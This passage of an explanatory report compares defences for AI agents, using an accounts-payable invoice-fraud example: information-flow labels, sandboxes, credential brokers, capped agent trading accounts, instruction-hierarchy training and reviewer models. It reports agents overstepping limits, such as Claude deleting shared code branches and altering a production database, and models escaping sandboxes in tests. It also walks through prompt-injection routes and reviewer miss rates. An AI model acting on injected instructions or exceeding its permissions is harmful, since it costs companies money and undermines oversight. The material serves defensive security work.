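| Send 4,200 euros to `#supplier.account` | The result, if the policy allows the call | Depends on the policy |

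Neither account number enters the planner's context, so that context is still trusted when the planner chooses to pay. Costa and colleagues' strictest policy also requires every argument to be trusted, and would block this payment for the same reason as CaMeL's strict rule. They suggest that a company can check only the arguments that matter, such as a message's recipient but not its text.

The FIDES paper tested a looser rule for bank transfers, which checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. That rule would have allowed the fraudulent payment if the planner had extracted the account number from the invoice and passed it on in a variable. A company that uses FIDES for payments needs a separate rule for the payee.

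FIDES also lets the planner read the invoice itself, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later payment.

In Costa and colleagues' model, labels also apply to data that tools write. If another agent copied an attacker's account number into the supplier table, the number would keep its untrusted label, so the payment check could refuse it. The company would have to add a place to store these labels, because an ordinary supplier table has none. It would also need a procedure for marking a new account as trusted once someone had confirmed it with the supplier.

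### Permission to read and permission to disclose

Confidentiality labels address a different problem: an agent may be allowed to read something but not to pass it on. Zhou and Zhang point out that even using an outside service to analyse a record discloses the record to that service.

A finance chief's agent in a group chat can reveal data that other members may not see. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026), who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, notes that the usual check covers only what the finance chief may read. Kolhe proposes that the software check who is in the chat before the agent retrieves anything, so that the agent gets only data every member may see.

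This check uses the same intersection of readers as before, but applies it earlier. If the agent never receives the salaries, it can't reveal them in a paraphrase, but the early check can also block legitimate answers. In Kolhe's example, a junior analyst asks for the quarter's compensation budget. The analyst might be allowed to know the total but not the salaries behind it, and the agent can't add up figures it can't read. A check on the outgoing message would also block the answer at first, because the total inherits the salaries' label. The company could add a rule that releases totals, but someone would have to decide whether the total for a team of two reveals too much.

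*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check on outgoing messages. Code tracks which records the agent has read, and a content checker compares the message with those records, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies. The checker works from a prompt, so it is probably less dependable than the tracking code.

A chat message can leak data outside the chat. A chat program may open a link to show a preview, so a link with a salary in its address can send the figure to an attacker's server before anyone clicks it. FIDES's test policy for messages therefore blocks untrusted links as well as checking the readers.

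### What the designs guarantee

If an agent fixes its plan in advance, text it reads later cannot add a step. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, stress that a fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a report from a website and email it to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will send it as planned. Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows. If the agent pays urgent invoices today and the rest at the end of the month, a sender can get an invoice paid sooner by marking it "urgent".

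Labels also can't show whether a document is true. If the clerk asks the agent to pay this morning's invoices and doesn't give the amounts, the agent can still pay a false invoice for 42,000 euros from a real supplier, because its plan was to take the amount from the invoice. The company could refuse amounts from untrusted sources, but then the agent couldn't pay any of the invoices until other software had compared them with the purchase orders.

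An agent can also overreach using only trusted data. If it finds two older invoices in the company's own ledger and decides to pay them, it breaks no integrity rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when every source is trustworthy.

FIDES guarantees a form of confidentiality that its designers call explicit secrecy. It stops secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to see it, but doesn't stop them from inferring secrets from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent pays a supplier early only when the company has plenty of cash, the supplier learns something about the company's bank balance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this gap because an attacker can use an agent's choices to leak data efficiently. It offers a stronger guarantee that covers such choices, though a probabilistic one. FIDES's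 designers, Costa and colleagues, chose the weaker property because preventing all such inferences would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a standard between these two. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent could not have produced it. Suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar doesn't count as a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would reveal the same information. If the instruction also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that does count.

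Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker can't see the timing of the agent's messages. Removing tools this way would hamper an accounts payable agent, which would lose send_payment when it opened the invoice. The proof also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injected payment that reveals nothing.

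### When the next step depends on the document

A fixed plan works for the invoice because the steps are the same whatever the invoice contains. In other tasks, the agent has to see some data before it can choose its next action. Costa and colleagues found that this was true of 43.8 per cent of the banking tasks and 5 per cent of the office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and chat systems. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design, because an attacker could have written the file.

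Christodorescu and colleagues give an example of why users want this flexibility. An agent asked to summarise a software issue finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. A program written in advance can do this only if its author thought of linked issues.

FIDES partly solves this by letting the planner ask the quarantined model a question and read the answer, which must be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. A yes or no can't contain an instruction to pay a different account. For the invoice, the planner could ask whether it mentions new bank details. If the answer is yes, the agent refers the invoice to the clerk. An attacker who tricks the quarantined model into answering no gains little, because the agent then pays the account on file.

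A one-word answer to a different question could do much more damage. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, where the answer determines whether confidential data leaves. Similarly, an agent shouldn't rely on the text of an invoice to find out whether a manager has approved it. Costa and colleagues did not enforce restricted answer formats in their benchmarks, so those results provide little evidence of how well this method works.

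Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but not the amounts. The planner decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. This didn't violate the policy, because the planner had seen only trusted data.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less rigid arrangement. A subagent can still call tools after reading untrusted text, but its labels limit which ones. After reading the invoice, for example, it might be able to save a draft but not make a payment.

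Supporters of these designs accept that agents will be unable to do some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who say their patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction matters less for an agent that handles accounts payable than for one that has to find out why a supplier keeps complaining.

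### Labels that spread

Because combined data takes the stricter label, labels tend to become more restrictive as the agent works. Suppose the agent in the earlier example adds a delivery record that only warehouse and sales staff may read. Nobody is on all three lists, so nobody may read the resulting note. Similarly, one untrusted email can make the rest of a long session untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and warns that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels.

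Hiding data in variables slows the spread of labels, and a company can also start a new session for each invoice. Costa and colleagues describe another method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the messages that influenced a model's answer. It then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer doesn't inherit labels from the others. Prudentia, a system that Zhou and Zhang discuss, gives the planner the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that avoids blocked actions and needs fewer approvals.

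*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which estimate how much information an output contains about each source. That could work for a summary, but even a small influence on the choice of payee may be too much. The paper also suggests giving more trust to material with a verified signature. A signed invoice would stop a stranger from impersonating the supplier, but not someone who had broken into the supplier's systems.

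Labels can also miss some of the influence that untrusted data has on an agent. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that this influence can pass through paraphrases, decisions and memories from earlier sessions. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected it better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. Because NeuroTaint analyses an agent's work afterwards, it could help investigate a fraudulent payment but not prevent it.

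All of this depends on labeling data correctly at the start. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to decide which sources to trust. It could use a classifier to check documents for injections and trust those that pass, but if the classifier missed one, the system would apply its fixed rules to a malicious document as if it were trusted.

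### When one agent instructs another

Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a third agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents safely handled the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

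The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem if it passed the invoice's text to a separate payment agent. The new account number would look like part of the clerk's request, and a policy based on provenance would accept it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, which the receiving agent can still check before making a payment. The coordinating agent could ask for a payment to "the supplier in the attached record", but it couldn't write the supplier's name into the instruction if the name came from the invoice. Agents completed somewhat fewer tasks under this restriction, although the drop was smaller for the strongest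 models than for most of the weaker ones.

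## The case for isolated environments and separate accounts

All the controls so far depend on telling a bad action from a good one, whether by its scope, its arguments or the source of its data. Supporters of isolation expect this to fail sometimes, so they limit in advance what the agent can reach and how much money it can lose. For the accounts-payable agent, this could mean a sandbox and a bank account that holds only enough for today's invoices.

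Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with web browsers, which have long dealt with a similar problem. A web page can load code written by strangers, so the browser runs each page in a sandbox and restricts which data the code can read. Agents also take in outside instructions as they work. But a browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and the page's owner chose to include the script. An agent often has neither safeguard, so it needs firm outer limits even more than a browser does.

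### What separates the agent from the machine

An agent whose only tools are read_invoice, query_suppliers and send_payment can't do much to the computer it runs on, because it can only run code that engineers wrote for those tools. Many agents can also run commands or write and run short programs, for example to add up the figures in a spreadsheet. Those programs can do anything the operating system allows, including reading a bank key from a settings file.

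A program opens files and network connections by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main kinds of sandbox differ in what they put between the program and the host machine's kernel.

The lightest kind of isolation runs the program on the host like any other, but the operating system's kernel blocks access to files and network connections that aren't on an approved list. A container also gives the program its own file system and view of the network, so the program can't see the user's documents unless someone shares them. The program still uses the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel could let it escape the container.

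gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real one. Firecracker, from AWS, runs a small virtual machine with a complete kernel of its own, and the computer's processor helps to keep the machine separate from the host. WebAssembly takes a different approach. It is a compact format for programs that have no access to files or the network at all, except through functions that the host program deliberately provides.

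| Method | What separates the agent from the host | Start-up cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | A list that the host's kernel enforces | Almost none | The program runs among the user's own files, so a gap in the list exposes them |
| Container | A separate file system and network view, but the same kernel | Usually under a second | A kernel bug or a carelessly shared folder can expose the host |
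| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Similar to a container | Slower for programs that make many system calls, and some programs don't work |
| Firecracker | A virtual machine with its own kernel | About an eighth of a second for the machine itself | Needs suitable hardware and more memory, and someone has to maintain the machine's software |
| WebAssembly | A format with no built-in access to the host | Can be under a millisecond | Many existing programs and libraries don't run in it |

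Start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose weaker isolation for a single agent, since a model often takes several seconds to write its next call. Memory and maintenance matter more, especially to a company that runs thousands of agents at once. WebAssembly could be enough for an agent that adds up invoice totals, but a virtual machine is better suited to one that installs and runs unfamiliar software. Capable models have broken out of sandboxes during tests, so a company should have other limits in place.

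### A list of permitted addresses

For an agent that uses APIs, two further controls matter more than the type of sandbox. The first is a proxy, a program that all the agent's network traffic has to pass through. It runs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it, and blocks connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. If the list contained only the bank's API and the supplier database, the accounts-payable agent couldn't send the supplier table to an attacker's server.

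Restrictions on files and on the network depend on each other. An agent that can read private files and connect anywhere can send those files to a stranger, and an agent with free access to files might change the settings that restrict its network access.

A simple proxy can identify which server the agent is connecting to but can't read the contents of the encrypted connection. If the list of allowed sites includes one where anyone can open an account, such as a file-sharing service, a misled agent could upload the supplier table to the attacker's account there. The proxy would also allow every payment, because the requests all go to the same bank. A more elaborate proxy can decrypt and inspect each request, but someone then has to write rules about payees and amounts, as with a policy engine.

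Agents that click through websites are harder to restrict, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends, since the browser has to send a message to make a payment, whatever the agent clicks. However, ceLLMate relies on website developers to explain what the messages mean, and that help would be hard to get from banks that block agents altogether.

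### Keeping the key out of the sandbox

The second control is a credential broker, a program that adds the real credential to a request after it has left the sandbox. The agent has only a placeholder:

```
agent sends:    pay 4200 EUR to the account on file, key = placeholder-17
broker checks:  this agent may use this key, and the request is for the bank
broker sends:   pay 4200 EUR to the account on file, key = the real key
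```

If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing its key, the attacker gets a placeholder that is useless outside the sandbox. The company can also replace the real key or cut off the agent by changing one setting in the broker.

In the invoice example, the host program already attaches the key, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to read it. A broker that holds the key on a separate machine prevents this.

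The broker has to send each key only to the service it belongs to, or an attacker could have it send a request to his own server and collect the key there. It also has to remove the key from any reply or error message that repeats it. The broker needs access to the unencrypted request to add the key, so a proxy that only forwards encrypted traffic can't do this job.

Like DPoP, a broker protects against credential theft but not against an agent that has been tricked into requesting a fraudulent payment. The broker will attach the company's key to that request unless it also checks the payee.

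### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, applies these ideas. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox based on operating-system rules, which uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. The commands that the agent runs can change files only in the folder it is working in. They reach the internet through a proxy whose list of permitted addresses starts empty, and the user has to approve each new one.

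The sandbox is partly meant to reduce how often the user has to approve commands. In one mode, commands inside it run without approval because the operating system limits what they can do. Anthropic points out that this limit applies to the running program, so it holds even if a harmless-looking command does more than its name suggests. A check of the command's text could miss the extra behavior.

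The defaults leave several gaps:

- Commands can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers usually keep their AWS and server login keys. An administrator has to block those files separately.
- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.
- If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. This goes through the usual permission process, which may ask the user.

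Companies can close each of these gaps in the settings, but the list of commands allowed to run outside the sandbox is harder to control, because developers can add to it even when the company manages the rest of the configuration. A later version of Anthropic's page includes a test in which users try to create a file outside the permitted folders. This is a sensible check because work can continue with the sandbox off.

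The bigger limitation for payments is that this sandbox covers only commands. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments explains that MCP servers and several built-in tools run outside it. If a developer connects Claude Code to a bank through an MCP server, the sandbox does not restrict the payment tool. Running the whole program in a container or a similar environment would limit the files and addresses the server can reach, but the allowed addresses would still have to include the bank's.

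### Trying a change before it counts

Isolation can also apply to the effects of an action. The company lets the agent make a change where it can do no harm and looks at the result, instead of trying to predict whether the change is safe.

Databases have long supported this through transactions, which group changes so that the database keeps all or none of them. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to give twelve German suppliers longer payment terms:

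```
BEGIN;
UPDATE suppliers SET payment_days = 60 WHERE country = 'DE';
-- the database reports 212 changed rows
ROLLBACK;
```

The agent's command would have changed all 212 German suppliers. Software detects that this is far more than the expected twelve and rolls back the transaction, leaving the table unchanged. The software has to control whether the transaction is committed or rolled back. In Anthropic's old PostgreSQL server, a query could end the transaction and escape its protection.

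A transaction suits only short checks, because the database may make other users wait until the transaction ends. For a review that takes hours, the company can give the agent a copy of the database instead. Some databases offer branches, which are copies that share all unchanged data with the original and store only the differences, so even a branch of a large database can be ready in seconds. The agent works on the branch, and a person or a program compares it with the original before accepting any changes.

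While an agent works on a branch, or copy, of a database, someone may edit the real table, so copying the whole branch back could erase those edits. It is safer to apply only the reviewed changes and to stop if any of the affected rows have changed since the agent started. A branch also contains the same bank details and salaries as the original, so it needs the same limits on who can read it. The agent must not have the real credentials while it works on a copy, because a payment tool that reads test invoices but connects to the real bank will send real money.

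A dry run is simpler. The agent calls the tool in a mode that reports what would happen without doing it, for example "this would pay 4,200 euros to the account on file". A company can also stage changes by having the agent add payments to a waiting list, which a separate program checks and sends at a set time, such as four o'clock. Until then, anyone who notices a mistake can remove the payment. Both methods help only if the agent has no other tool that pays immediately, and if the payment sent is the same one that someone checked.

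If an agent makes a mistake, the company may be able to offset it with a compensating action, as accountants usually do when they correct a wrong ledger entry by adding an opposite one instead of deleting it. An agent that refunds the wrong customer could ask for the money back, but the customer might refuse. Compensating actions also can't undo a leak, such as an agent sending a salary list to a stranger.

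### Payments that cannot be rolled back

Rolling back a company's database doesn't reverse payments made through its bank. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and then damages the supplier table, so an engineer restores last night's backup. The table is correct again, but the restored ledger shows the invoice as unpaid, and the next payment run may pay it again. The idempotency key that should prevent this may also be lost if the payment service stored it in the same database. Before restarting the agent, the company has to compare the restored ledger with its bank statement. It also needs backups that the agent can't delete, as the loss of backups at PocketOS showed.

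How far a company can reverse the payment itself depends on how it paid:

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bank transfer | The company can usually cancel it | The company depends on the banks or the recipient to return the money |
| Instant bank transfer | There are only seconds in which to act | The same, and the recipient may already have moved the money |
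| Card purchase | The seller can often cancel it | The buyer can ask for a refund or dispute the charge, but may lose |
| Stock order | The customer can cancel it while it is open | The customer can sell the shares again, at whatever price the market offers |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | There is little or no time to cancel | Only the recipient can send the money back |

An instant transfer would be the worst way to pay the fraudulent invoice, because the company would have almost no time to notice the fraud. If the supplier's terms allow thirty days, the agent doesn't need to pay instantly. A company could let the agent schedule transfers for the next day and allow only staff to make instant payments.

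### Robinhood's agent accounts

When an agent handles money that it might lose for good, the company or customer can at least limit how much the agent holds. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US stockbroker with around 29 million customers, announced a consumer product based on this idea (Robinhood, 2026). Customers can connect their own agents through MCP to a trading account separate from their other investments. The agent can trade only with money the customer has moved into that account. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

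The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include one that simulates a stock order and returns any warnings, one that places the order, and one that cancels an order that is still open. None reverses a completed trade. Robinhood says that agents will show customers a preview when appropriate, but warns that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. Because the preview depends on the agent's behaviour, it is a much weaker safeguard than the separate account.

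Customers can give a shopping agent a virtual credit card. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that the agent doesn't get the main card number, and the customer can delete the virtual card without replacing the real one. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, customers either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit. The agent fetches the virtual card number and enters it at the checkout, so this is not a credential broker. If a fake shop stole the number, the customer would be relying on the limit, the approvals or Robinhood's fraud checks. Fortune (2026) notes that the payment companies Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents.

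On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that customers can set up inside its app, using models from OpenAI and other companies. These agents also trade from a separate account, and customers have to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time, and that all customers would have access that week. Robinhood itself said the agents were "coming soon" and only for eligible US customers. Finder, a financial comparison site, later reported that approvals were still rolling out for customers who connect an outside agent.

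Robinhood says that customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts by late September, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Daily tool use is a poor measure of how much the agents trade, because it includes actions such as looking up a share price.

### The most a customer can lose

Suppose a customer puts 500 dollars into the agent's account and adds nothing later. The account can't borrow, and the agent can only buy shares and sell shares it already owns. In the worst case, everything it buys becomes worthless:

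```
largest loss = money deposited − lowest possible value of the account
             = 500 − 0
             = 500 dollars
```

This guarantee holds whether the agent misunderstands the customer, follows an injected instruction or picks bad shares. It holds even if the agent makes a thousand trades, because each purchase uses money already in the account. None of the earlier controls gives such a simple guarantee, and this one doesn't depend on judging whether a particular trade is sensible.

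Borrowing is the first of several things that would break the limit, though. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing the in-app agent before its release, warns that customers who trade with borrowed money can lose more than they put in. A 500-dollar account would probably be too small to borrow, but a larger one might qualify. If a customer deposits 5,000 dollars and the agent borrows another 5,000, it can buy shares worth 10,000. If the shares suddenly fall by 60 per cent, they are worth 4,000, so the customer loses the whole deposit and still owes 1,000 dollars.

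Some investments can also lose more than they cost. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at first, but Finder reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency. An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Someone who only buys options can normally lose no more than he paid, but *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's page for the new agents, warns that certain complex strategies can lose more than the original investment. Finder says agents can't place orders that combine several options, which rules out many of those strategies for now. A customer who relies on the 500-dollar limit would have to check whether it still caps his losses whenever Robinhood adds a new type of investment.

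The limit also fails if the customer keeps adding money to the account. Someone who adds 500 dollars every month could lose 6,000 in a year. A monthly limit on the virtual card has the same problem. If the limit is 500 dollars and resets on the first, an agent could spend 500 on the last day of one month and another 500 the next morning. A customer who approves each purchase doesn't have to set a monthly limit, so one careless approval could cost much more.

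Keeping the balance low limits losses more reliably than disconnecting the agent. Under the employee agreement, switching off the agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received, and the customer is still bound by them. In an account without borrowing, those orders can't push the loss above $500, but the customer may not be able to save what is left. The public terms may differ, but an executed order can't be cancelled under either version.

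Customers can also lose money outside the separate account, since they may have to pay for the model's use and owe tax on earlier gains. More seriously, limiting what the agent can trade does not limit what it can reveal. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that a connected trading agent can read all the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. A misled agent could pass these details to a fraudster, who could use them to make a convincing phone call about the customer's main savings. Robinhood's card connection shows the agent only the virtual card's details and history.

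A limit on each customer's account also doesn't limit the total amount that agents control. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts by the autumn. If each account held $500, agents would control $100 million. Many of those agents run on the same few models, so a false news story might mislead thousands of them at once. Someone who already owned the shares the agents rushed to buy could sell at a profit, even though no customer lost more than $500. Roberts raises a similar worry about agents moving into or out of an investment together.

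### A harmful payment within the limits

A company can copy Robinhood's arrangement by giving its accounts-payable agent a separate bank account with no overdraft. Each morning, other software could add up the approved invoices due that day and transfer that amount to the account. If the invoice for 4,200 euros were the only one, the agent could lose at most 4,200 euros that day.

But the company could still lose all the money in the account. The agent reads the notice of new bank details and asks to pay the attacker. The sandbox allows the connection because the bank is on the list, the broker adds the right key, and the account holds the right amount, so the attacker gets the money even though every part of the isolation works. To stop this payment, the company also needs to check the payee.

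The limit also has to be large enough to cover the payments the agent is supposed to make. A large company might pay 250,000 euros of invoices on an ordinary day, so its agent's account would have to hold that much in the morning. The company could transfer the money in smaller amounts during the day, but before each transfer it would need some reason to believe that the earlier payments were correct. If software refilled the account whenever it ran low, a misled agent could empty it repeatedly.

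A fixed balance also helps the company notice unapproved payments. If an attacker gets the agent to pay an extra invoice, the account won't hold enough for that payment and all the approved ones. One of them will fail, and the finance department will have to find out why, perhaps on the same day instead of when the company next checks its bank statement. The notice of new bank details wouldn't trigger this warning, because the false payment is for the same amount as the real one.

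## The case for judgement by the model, a reviewer model or a person

The controls described so far mostly apply rules that someone wrote in advance. Limiting payments to accounts in the supplier table, for example, also blocks payments to a supplier who really has changed banks. A fixed refund deadline rejects a customer who asks two days late because she was in hospital. Supporters of judgement argue that nobody can foresee every legitimate request, so something that understands the context has to decide the unusual ones. That could be the agent itself, a second model that reviews its actions, or a person.

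### Training the agent to rank its instructions

The training that makes a model favour its user's instructions over a document's relies on a ranking of sources. OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, puts the model maker's own system message first, then the developer who built the application, then the user, and tool output last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a procedure that starts with every possible response and narrows the choice one source at a time:

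```
allowed = every possible response
for each source, from the system message down to tool output:
    narrower = responses in allowed that also follow this source
    if narrower is not empty, allowed = narrower
    otherwise, ignore this source's instruction
```

If the developer tells the accounts-payable agent to pay only accounts in the supplier table, the notice on the invoice conflicts with that instruction, and the model should ignore the notice. But if the developer didn't mention accounts, paying the new account is one way to do what the clerk asked, which was to pay the invoice. Taken literally, the procedure then has the agent pay the account in the notice, because no higher-ranked instruction rules it out.

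It can also be hard to tell what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain information in one conversation but amounts to a request to share confidential project details in another.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow the ranking. Each exercise has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that grades the response. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tests it and revises it. Other exercises contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini doesn't learn to refuse everything.

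After training, the model's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and its score against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The training also made the model's answers to ordinary questions slightly worse. They beat an older model's answers 66 per cent of the time, down from 71. These are OpenAI's own results, and keeping a PIN secret is much simpler than deciding whether a supplier has changed banks.

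According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic claims a stronger result for a larger model, Claude Opus 5, which it says resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The article also reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A model that resists attackers can still do more than it was asked to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company in which Claude deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes each incident to an overeager model, not an attacker.

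On a long job, an agent may also lose track of what the user told it, because the host program replaces older parts of the context with a summary when the context gets too long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17 per cent of the user's constraints on average. If the clerk says in the morning to leave the disputed invoices alone, that instruction may be gone by the afternoon, and training cannot make the model follow an instruction it no longer has. Storing the user's constraints separately preserved most of them.

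Supporters of training can reply that a well-trained agent attempts fewer bad payments, which leaves fewer for every other control to catch. Training also helps against injections that change only the agent's written answer, which checks on tool calls can't stop.

### A second model that reviews each action

An agent that has accepted the notice as genuine is unlikely to catch its own mistake, so some developers have a second model approve or stop each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use this mode by default from 14 August.

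Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project folder without review. Most other actions, including commands and calls to outside tools, go through up to two stages of review. The reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking it. If it decides to block, it considers the same material again with more reasoning and may reverse its decision. If the action is still blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

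The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the tool results so that injected text can't reach the reviewer. In the invoice case, this would be a drawback because the reviewer couldn't tell the supplier's account from the attacker's. It would see the clerk's request and a call that sends 4,200 euros to an account number, but not the invoice or the supplier table. It might stop the payment because the clerk never named an account, but then it would stop a correct payment too. A company could give the reviewer the account number on file, although ordinary software can compare two account numbers more reliably.

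Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with much worse results:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Not measured |
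| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands in a controlled study | 11% | Not measured |
| besthub.dev: 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The stress test used requests in which permitted and forbidden targets were similar, such as two jobs of which the agent should cancel only one. Auto mode's built-in rules let some of the actions through before they reached the reviewer. The reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. besthub.dev notes that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because the tests contain different kinds of cases. A company can't assume that any of these figures applies to its own payments without testing the reviewer on payments.

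In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to clean up some proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. A reviewer could similarly take a clerk's request to "settle up with this supplier" as permission to pay the two disputed invoices.

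### What a 90 per cent reviewer lets through

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer model catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others:

| | Harmful actions (10) | Legitimate actions (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops | 9 | About 100 |
| Reviewer allows | 1 | About 9,890 |

One harmful action goes through. The reviewer stops about 109 actions, of which only about nine are harmful. An employee who checks each stopped action will soon learn that most are fine. If he approves two of the harmful ones by mistake, three harmful actions go through instead of one.

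Whether that is acceptable depends on the missed action. A company can tolerate a badly worded email, but one false invoice for 42,000 euros may cost more than the agent saves in a year. A stricter reviewer would catch more harmful actions but add to the 100 false alarms. Anthropic's figures show this trade-off. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of real overreach, but it stopped 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

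The example also treats the harmful actions as accidents, but an attacker can reword the invoice and send it again. If a reviewer had a 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt independently, at least one of ten attempts would get through 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that catches one version of a trick will often catch the next. But a fixed rule about payees would stop all ten attempts.

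Anthropic defends auto mode mainly by arguing that the realistic alternative is a tired user who clicks "approve". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Maker and checker

Banks and finance departments have long applied separation of duties to payments through the maker-checker rule. One employee enters a payment, and another must approve it before the system sends it. An agent that enters payments is the maker, so it must have no way to use the checker's login.

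Companies usually set thresholds so that the checker doesn't have to look at everything. For the accounts-payable agent, they could look like this:

| Payment | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 euros, to an account on file | Nobody, within a daily total |
| Up to 10,000 euros, to an account on file, sent the next day | One person |
| More than 10,000 euros, or any instant transfer above 500 euros | Two people |
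| Any amount, to a new or changed account | One person confirms the account with the supplier, and another approves |

The one-day delay leaves time to cancel a mistaken payment, and the daily total stops an agent from splitting a large payment into many small ones. European banks also combine a limit on each payment with a limit on several payments together. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip its usual identity check on the customer for an online payment of up to 30 euros. The bank can skip the check for successive payments up to a limit of either 100 euros in total or five payments, depending on which measure it chooses.

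### How carefully people approve

Published figures suggest that people approve almost everything. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97 per cent in August 2026. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that people were careless.

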